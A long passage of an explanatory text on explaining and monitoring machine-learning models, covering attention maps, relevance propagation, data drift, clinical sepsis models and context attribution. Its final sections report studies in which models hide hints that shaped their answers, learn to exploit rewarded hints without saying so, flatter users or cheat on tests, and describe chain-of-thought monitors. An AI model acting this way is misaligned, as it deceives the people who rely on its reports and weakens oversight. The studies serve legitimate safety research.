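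Their own experiments began by fixing all the attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this barely reduced performance, so the attention layer contributed little there and its weights were weak evidence for either side of the dispute. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, they trained an *adversary*, a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions across the whole dataset while using different attention weights. This was harder than changing the weights for one text at a time, but it worked. On film reviews, an adversary with substantially different weights had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

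To find out whether the adversary's weights were as meaningful as the original's, they gave both to a simple model that looks at each word separately. A stronger adversary, with weights further from the original's, supplied the last row of this table of F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
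| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model most, so they do pick out words that are useful for the task. However, a particular network may not have relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversarial models should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, which readers find convincing but which may not match the model's calculation.

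The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and neither shows that an attention map faithfully explains a single decision. Transformers probably have the same problem. Its likely cause was that the encoder mixed information between words before the attention layer, and a transformer does this in every layer.

### Combining the layers

*Attention rollout* tries to trace the mixing back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer and give half of the total weight to the token's own old vector, which the layer carries forward. They then multiply the resulting matrices from the first layer to the last:

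A = ½ W + ½ I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

W is the averaged attention matrix and I is the identity matrix, which represents each token's own vector. Take a text of two tokens in which the second gives 0.8 of its attention to the first and 0.2 to itself. After the adjustment, these become 0.4 and 0.6. The first token can attend only to itself, because a model that writes text from left to right can't look ahead. After two such layers, the first token's share of the second position is:

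0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64

After three layers, the first token's share is 0.78. It keeps growing with each layer, even though the attention pattern is the same in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias towards early tokens and say that rollout needs a correction before anyone applies it to such models.

They tested rollout on a small transformer without this restriction. The model had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, which in "the key to the cabinets …" depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured the effect. The final layer's raw attention correlated with these effects at 0.29, and rollout at 0.71. On a sentiment task with a larger model, they compared rollout with gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13.

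Rollout leaves out the value vectors and feed-forward networks, so it has the problem Kobayashi and colleagues identified. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, unlike Grad-CAM, rollout also ignores which class the model chose. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing how attention spreads information, not how the model's internal vectors change.

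*Layer-wise relevance propagation* includes more of the network. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs added 3 and 2 to its value, they get 6 and 4. Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies a weight by a value. AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives half the relevance to each and has a further rule for the softmax. It takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report that it was more faithful than existing methods on several language models, including LLaMA 2, and on vision transformers.

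The equal split can make the explanation depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, illustrate this by multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24:

| Order of calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any of the three numbers to zero would lower the result by 24, so they are equally important by that measure. The same fault appeared in two small networks that computed identical functions in different orders. Their AttnLRP explanations had a correlation of only 0.79.

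You and colleagues also compared several methods with the effect of hiding one token at a time from BERT. CP-LRP is an older form of relevance propagation that treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. The table shows average correlations:

| Method | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
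| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

When tokens were instead deleted cumulatively, in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on single sentences and slightly worse on reviews, so which method does better depends partly on the test. *Revisiting LRP* reports that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore the part of the input that encodes word order, so the relevance scores don't sum to the correct total.

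*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why attention should be used to rank inputs when other methods exist for that purpose. The question is reasonable, but the near-zero scores for integrated gradients show that replacing an attention map with a gradient method doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, one uninformative token, called an *attention sink*, dominates the attention map. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. This token is usually a marker for the start of the text. In image models, the sinks are patches of plain background.

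The common explanation is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even if no token is relevant. In that case, the head does the least harm if its weight falls on a token with a short value vector. This fits the pattern that Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separators. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the explanation with a proof for tasks in which the model must respond to a trigger.

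The proof concerns why models need sinks, but models can form them in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to three interacting parts: a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward network's treatment of position information, and the structure of the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each part is missing from at least one other model that still has a sink, so those models must form theirs differently.

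One way to prevent sinks is to change the softmax so that a head can give little weight to everything. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal to add a constant to the denominator. Suppose three tokens all have a score of −3. Ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. With a constant of 1, each gets 0.04:

exp(−3) / [1 + 3 exp(−3)] = 0.04

Another approach, *gated attention*, multiplies a head's output by a number that is calculated from the input and can be close to zero. Su and colleagues report that gating reduces sinks and improves performance, although *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that it adds parameters and complexity. Developers usually build the gates in before training. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) instead added them to already trained Qwen3 models by fine-tuning. Its own method, which doesn't suppress sinks directly inside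 the attention module, got better results than gating on question-answering benchmarks. Such comparisons measure how well the model answers, so they don't show whether its attention maps become more faithful.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports that deleting the first token from a trained model can badly damage its output, even though many of the attention heads that focus on it are redundant. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes, are less affected. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that their attention sinks moved between passes and that hiding the main ones did little harm.

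A developer might remove the sink from the attention map without changing the model, but this can also be misleading. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the start marker, 0.04 to a flood clause and 0.01 to a fire clause. If the software drops the marker and rescales the rest, the flood clause appears to get 80% of the attention, even though the head may have been almost idle.

### Learning which heads to use

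*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) makes the best case for attention as a basis for explanation. It starts from the observation that attention heads have different functions. In one example, a model is given a report of an American football game and lists the lengths of a kicker's field goals. One head gives high weights to the numbers 27, 21 and 25 in the report, while two others highlight apparently unrelated words, so averaging the heads would obscure the useful one.

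Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head and adds up the weighted attention to each passage:

score of passage s = Σ θₗₕ × attentionₗₕ(s)

Here l is the layer, h is the head, and the attention to a passage is summed over the passage's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. To find the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples. For each one, they hid about half of the source text at random, 32 separate times, and measured how this changed the probability of the original answer. They chose the coefficients that best predicted those changes. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. AT2 can then score a new answer in less than half the time of a single run.

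The researchers tested AT2 on two models that answered from supplied documents and on one that wrote out its reasoning first. It consistently did better than average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as fitting a new formula to many removals for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task. When the researchers used the scores to discard less important passages and had the model answer again, its answers improved.

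AT2 shows that attention weights contain information about which passages influenced an answer, but that they first have to be calibrated by removing text. Its accuracy measures how well it predicts the effect of these removals, and a passage can influence an answer without supporting it. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

### Limits for large models

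Nobody can inspect all the attention maps of a large model. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so it produces 9,216 maps for each text. For a text of 2,000 tokens, each map contains about 2 million weights, and all the maps together contain about 18 billion. Any picture of attention therefore shows a selection or an average of the maps, and its appearance depends on how someone chose the heads.

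The weights may also be missing from memory. FlashAttention, a widely used program for calculating attention, processes the attention matrix in small blocks and never stores all of it. An operator who runs the model can recalculate the relevant weights from the model's internal vectors. AT2 takes less than half the time of a model run, including this step.

Hosted model services usually don't return attention weights. If the insurer's assistant runs on one that doesn't, the insurer can't draw an attention map or use AT2, but it can still remove the flood clause from the context and see whether the answer changes.

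## Monitoring predictive models for drift

A bank or hospital that can explain its model's outputs also needs to know whether they are still accurate. For a credit model or an image classifier, the most direct check is to wait for the outcomes and compare them with the predictions. If a bank accepts 100 customers with an average estimated risk of 5%, about five should default over the next 12 months, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). Eight defaults could be chance, and the bank would need thousands of accounts to detect a rise from 5% to 6%. It also has to wait a year for the outcomes, so most monitoring methods are designed to give an earlier warning.

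### What can change

Drift is a change, after a model's release, in the data it receives or in the relation between that data and the outcome. *Input drift* is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs X. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome Y given inputs X.

*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives examples of both input drift and concept drift. When wages rise across an economy, applicants' incomes rise too, which is input drift. A sudden economic downturn can cause concept drift. Two people might submit identical loan applications a year apart, the first with a 5% risk of default and the second with a 9% risk. Checking the applications can't reveal this change. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that concept drift is prevalent in tabular data, and suggests that tables often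 lack variables that affect the outcome. For instance, a bank's table may have no column for whether the applicant's employer is about to close.

Faulty data can look like input drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people have lost interest, or because the software failed to match subscribers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The service may need to retrain its model in the first case, but in the second it needs to repair the data.

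### The population stability index

Banks often check for input drift with the population stability index (PSI). The software divides a column into groups, such as age bands, and compares each group's current share of applicants, pⱼ, with its share when the bank built the model, qⱼ:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose half the applicants were under 40 and half were older, and the shares are now 70% and 30%:

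PSI = 0.2 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17

By convention, an index value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. In their review, du Pisanie and colleagues note that these thresholds don't account for the number of people or groups, although both affect how large the index can get by chance. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two samples.

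When the data hasn't drifted, the population stability index (PSI) averages roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of new cases. With ten groups, that is 0.18 for 50 new cases and 0.018 for 500. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift, using ten groups per column and an alarm threshold of 0.2. The PSI exceeded the threshold on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300.

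### Alarms about harmless changes

A significance test accounts for sample size, but in a large sample it detects changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. Chance typically moves the share in a sample this large by only 0.16 percentage points, so the half-point rise is strong evidence of change (p = 0.15%). Among 1,000 customers, chance typically moves the share by 1.6 points, and the test would miss the same rise.

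They recommend also calculating an effect size, which doesn't depend on the number of customers:

effect size = |p − q| / √(q(1 − q)) = 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01

This is far below 0.1, their suggested threshold for a change of practical importance.

Repeated testing adds more false alarms. If a bank tests 14 independent columns every day at the 5% level, at least one will raise a false alarm on about half of all days, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51. Dividing the 5% by 14 fixes this but makes real changes harder to detect.

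Even a large, real change in the inputs may do no harm. The model may barely use the column that changed, or the new cases may be easier to predict. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) tested drift detectors for tabular foundation models on 14 datasets with known shifts. On one of them, a dataset about adults' incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm on almost every batch.

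The researchers' own detector raised no alarm on that dataset, but it did on nearly every batch of data about diabetes patients, where accuracy had also risen. They argue that some false alarms like these are unavoidable. Accuracy falls only if the model receives more of the kinds of cases it gets wrong, and a detector can't identify those cases without access to outcomes.

### When outcomes arrive late

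A payment company may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge weeks later. In the meantime, it can estimate its model's performance from the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model flags ten payments and gives each an 80% probability of fraud. If its probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that 80% of such payments really are fraudulent, the company should expect eight frauds and two false alarms. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes this method, which adds up the probabilities p:

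expected correct alarms = Σ p over flagged cases

expected false alarms = Σ (1 − p) over flagged cases

expected missed cases = Σ p over unflagged cases

If the other 990 payments have an average probability of 0.2%, the company should expect about two missed frauds.

The estimate fails if the probabilities stop being correct. If criminals change their methods and only half of the flagged payments are fraudulent, the company will still expect eight frauds in every ten when there are five. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same new inputs can be consistent with different levels of accuracy, so every estimation method has to assume something about what kind of change occurred.

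Leest and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong assumption. *Importance weighting* assumes that the mix of subscribers has changed, so it gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones. *Optimal transport* assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed, so it matches current cases to past ones and keeps the old outcomes. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score for the streaming service's model.

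| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held. When the assumption failed, the method's estimate was worse than assuming that performance hadn't changed. Engineers therefore need to check the data pipeline before they trust an estimate.

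A company can also use a *proxy outcome*, an early event that tends to precede the real one. A bank that defines default as three missed payments in a year could count how many new customers miss their first payment. Missed payments are observed, not predicted, so they can reveal concept drift that the model's probabilities can't. However, a temporary payment holiday would reduce missed first payments without necessarily preventing later defaults. The bank should use older loans to check that the proxy predicted the final outcome, and repeat the check as new loans mature.

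### Drift in attributions

A bank can track its model's SHAP values instead of the inputs. SHAP values divide the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the input columns. The software calculates these values for each new batch of applicants and compares each column's values with those from an earlier period.

This can reveal a change in how the columns' values combine. In the earlier example, a long repayment term raises the risk by 4 points for older applicants and lowers it by 4 for younger ones. Suppose a short term has no effect, and the four combinations of age and term are equally common at first. Later, every older applicant chooses a long term and every younger one a short term. The SHAP values below use the original applicants as the baseline.

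| Applicant | Share before | Share after | SHAP value of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, long term | 25% | 50% | +1 point |
| Older, short term | 25% | 0% | −1 point |
| Younger, long term | 25% | 0% | −1 point |
| Younger, short term | 25% | 50% | +1 point |

Half the applicants are still older and half still have long terms, so the PSI is zero for both columns. But the average SHAP value for term rises from 0 to 1 point, and the average for age rises by the same amount, so the average predicted risk rises by 2 points. A test on pairs of columns would also find this change, but a table with many columns has a great many pairs to test.

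Tracking attributions can also prevent some alarms about harmless changes. If a column changes but the model never uses it, its marginal SHAP values stay at zero. *ShapShift* (2026) traces a change in the average prediction to its source by dividing it among shifts in the make-up of subgroups. In the loan example, this could help the bank see that older applicants are increasingly using long loan terms.

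However, attributions depend only on the inputs and the model. If a recession doubles everyone's risk of default but applicants' details stay the same, their SHAP values stay the same too. The 2025 thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* acknowledges that nobody can identify concept drift without outcomes.

### Images and text

Software can monitor an image model by recording the activations in one of the network's later layers and measuring how far the activations for new images are from those for the training images. These activations are more useful than single pixels, which help little with either monitoring or explanation. Software can also track the network's confidence, usually the probability of its top class.

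A network can be very confident about an image unlike any in its training data. A bird classifier has to divide 100% probability among the birds it was trained to recognize, even if the photograph shows an apple. Unusually strong activations can also raise its confidence. If the scores for two classes are 2 and 0, softmax gives the first 88%. An unfamiliar image that activates the same features twice as strongly might get scores of 4 and 0, and softmax would then give the first class 98%. Ordinary training teaches the network to separate the known classes, but doesn't include images that should get low confidence for every class.

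Distances are not always better. Nguyen and colleagues also tested images and text. They converted these into activations with pretrained networks, then classified the activations with a tabular foundation model. The table gives the percentage of batches that triggered an alarm. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the centre of the training data, allowing for the data's usual spread.

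| Data | Loss of accuracy | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 4.5 points | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Online comments | 7.4 points | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Tissue slides | 8.9 points | 97% | 43% | 95% |
| Small photographs | 12.4 points | 96% | 55% | 10% |

Confidence did best overall. It raised more alarms on the three harmful shifts and fewer on the faces, where the researchers considered the loss negligible. But these datasets contained familiar classes in new settings, such as tissue from a different hospital, so the results don't show that confidence would detect an apple among the birds. An operator can track both confidence and distance and inspect a sample of cases when either changes.

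Software can also withhold a prediction for an unfamiliar case. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a deep network that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" instead of estimating their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed clinical model also concerned sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, developed a model that calculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic developed the model using data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

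Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays, but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and found just 183 whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Drift was probably not the main reason Epic's sepsis model was less accurate than claimed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. A monitor that compared new inputs with the training data might have detected no problem, because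 the fault lay in what the model had learned to predict.

The pandemic then suddenly changed the mix of patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

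Slower drift can also add errors. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a different sepsis model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 intensive-care patients, the model missed about one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had for the earlier patients.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But to detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare needed 37.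 At those thresholds, 13% of flagged visits at Michigan and 25% at Emory involved sepsis. A hospital therefore can't simply copy another's threshold, and the paper recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

### A monitoring trial in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of monitoring a model without using patient outcomes, on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's recent outputs with those for earlier patients, using a 14-day window.

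The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests. When the researchers checked the outcomes, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease had fallen by 0.12. The monitor detected no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but with the 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

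In simulated retraining, updating the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. Training on the previous 60 days of data gave the best results, because longer periods led to overfitting and made the model lose patterns it had learned earlier.

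## Explaining what a large language model wrote

Monitoring might show that the insurer's assistant is usually right, but it can't show why the assistant said that a customer's policy covers flood damage. To find out, an investigator can change the documents the model received, read the reasons it wrote, or examine the activations inside the network.

### Removing passages from the context

The obvious test is to delete the flood clause and see whether the answer changes, but deleting one passage at a time can be misleading. If the policy and its summary page both list flood cover, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear irrelevant.

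Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid this by removing many passages at once. Their software splits the context into sentences and keeps or drops each one at random. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the software calculates how probable the original answer would have been with the shortened context, and repeats this for other random selections. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

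log-odds of the original answer = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was missing, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The formula uses log-odds, as the linear credit score did, because the sum can fall outside a probability's range of 0 to 1.

Suppose only two sentences affect the answer about floods, a clause in the policy and a line in a brochure.

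| Flood clause | Brochure line | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 90% | 2.2 |
| Present | Missing | 80% | 1.4 |
| Missing | Present | 30% | −0.8 |
| Missing | Missing | 15% | −1.7 |

Removing the clause lowers the log-odds by about 3.1 on average, and removing the brochure line lowers them by about 0.85. These effects hardly depend on each other, so their sum is close to the effect of removing both. When two passages duplicate each other, both are missing in about a quarter of the runs, and the formula gives each passage roughly half of their joint effect, much as Shapley's rule would.

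For a context of 98 sentences, ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs to determine the 98 weights and the constant. ContextCite needs fewer because it uses the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depended on only a handful of sentences, which makes the lasso a good fit. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. AT2, the attention-based method described earlier, learns from the same kind of removals in advance, so it doesn't have to repeat them for each answer.

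Removal can also change what the remaining text means. If the software drops the heading "Exclusions" but keeps the list below it, the things the policy doesn't cover read as things it does. The scores then partly reflect how the model responds to documents that no insurer would issue. Marginal SHAP has the same weakness when it creates impossible loan applicants.

ContextCite can also miss the source of a sentence in a long answer. When it scores the second sentence, it leaves the first in place. If the first sentence already repeats the flood clause, the model can take the information from there, and deleting the clause from the policy may have little effect. The investigator should therefore score the first sentence too.

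### Causes and citations

Many assistants attach citations to their answers, listing sources said to support what they wrote. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this *corroborative* attribution. Their method, ContextCite, measures which parts of the context caused the model to write a statement, which they call *contributive* attribution.

If the assistant misread a clause about burst pipes and concluded that the policy covers floods, ContextCite would give that clause a high score, because removing it makes the answer less likely. A search for text supporting the answer would find nothing. An employee with both results could see that the answer was wrong and which clause to rewrite.

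A model also sometimes cites a source accurately without having relied on it. It may have learned from its training data that policies of this kind cover fire, and then cite a clause that confirms this, though it would have given the same answer without the clause. If the insurer later removed fire cover from the policy, the assistant might still tell customers they had it, and a check of the citations before the change would have found no errors.

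Researchers usually measure citation accuracy with two fractions:

precision = (citations that support their statement) / (all citations)

recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (all statements)

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the cited answers of four search engines. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Neither figure measures whether the cited passage influenced the answer. Those products have changed a great deal since, and an insurer would learn more by checking a few hundred of its own assistant's answers.

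The causal scores can also help check the accuracy of a model's statements. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had a model check its own statements against only the passages that ContextCite had selected, which greatly improved its ability to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. A statement is less likely to be accurate if the passages that caused it don't support it.

### Asking the model for its reasons

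If the customer asked the assistant why it gave that answer, the model would generate an explanation the same way it generates any other text. That process doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the calculation behind the first answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls the faithfulness of a model's explanations of its own answers questionable, partly because models tend to write what the user seems to want to hear. It also notes that the explanations, like the answers, can vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence for or against their faithfulness. Adding a request for an explanation to the prompt sometimes makes the answers worse.

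Self-explanations can still carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which other models had to predict how a model would answer, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. A second measure compares this gain with the room for improvement:

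share of errors corrected = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations removed a third of the errors. The best models in the study reached about this level. But an explanation can help predict a model's answers and still be wrong about how the model calculates them.

### Reasoning written before the answer

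A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers now train many models to produce long ones. The reasoning is in the model's context when it generates the answer, so unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can influence the answer.

Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an account of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

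*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists several ways written reasoning can differ from the model's actual computation and gives a test for each.

| How the text can mislead | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes an argument for it | Plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The extra tokens give the model room to calculate, but the words don't describe the calculation | Alter or shorten the reasoning and check whether the answers get worse |
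| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning and check whether the answers get worse |

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers have most often planted hints in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for instance by arranging the answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning didn't mention the bias. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this design can prove that the biasing feature affects the answer by some route other than the stated argument, because the test cases differ only in that feature and the reasoning never mentions it.

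Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test in 2025 to models trained to reason. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that acknowledged it, so detail is not a sign that the reasoning is complete. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using the hint earned a reward. The models learned to use it but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning.

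### How much depends on the scoring

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or about 29%. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

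The rates also depended on how Young scored the same texts. One method used a single LLM judge to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of LLM judges.

| The hint | Single judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
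| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Almost all of the relevant texts mentioned the professor, but the judge accepted only about half of them as admitting that the professor's opinion mattered. A model could write that a professor favours C, then give a separate argument for C, and so pass a test for mentioning the hint but fail a test for admitting its influence. Comparisons between studies are therefore unreliable. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier one. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model might account for the difference.

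A simple keyword count also found mentions of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93% and zero. A customer who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that is explicit in the reasoning.

Some explanations that don't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that incompleteness explains part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests. Similarly, a doctor's two-line note can be true even though it leaves out most of what she considered.

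The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for a considered answer. Models trained to reason had fewer such inconsistencies than others, but still had some.

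### When a model needs to write things down

A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything about it, but carrying out a long plan that way is harder because the model has to keep track of its intermediate results. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, bases its reply to the hint studies on this difference. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and the experiments suggest that it might. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad used for tasks that need memory or planning, from which an investigator can learn a lot even if it doesn't record every thought.

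Researchers call this narrower property *monitorability*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines it as whether a monitor can use the reasoning to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions, and distinguishes it from faithfulness. If the assistant's reasoning includes the sentence "The policy doesn't mention floods, but the customer will be happier if I say yes," a monitor can flag the answer even if the reasoning leaves out other influences on it.

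OpenAI tests its models for monitorability with a set of tasks that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some tasks contain a planted hint. Others, such as certain mathematical proofs, have few possible solutions, so the researchers know which steps the model must have taken. In a third group, the researchers can check the model's behaviour independently, for instance whether its code cheated on a test. The score combines the monitor's successes on both kinds of case:

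score = (share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that detects 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

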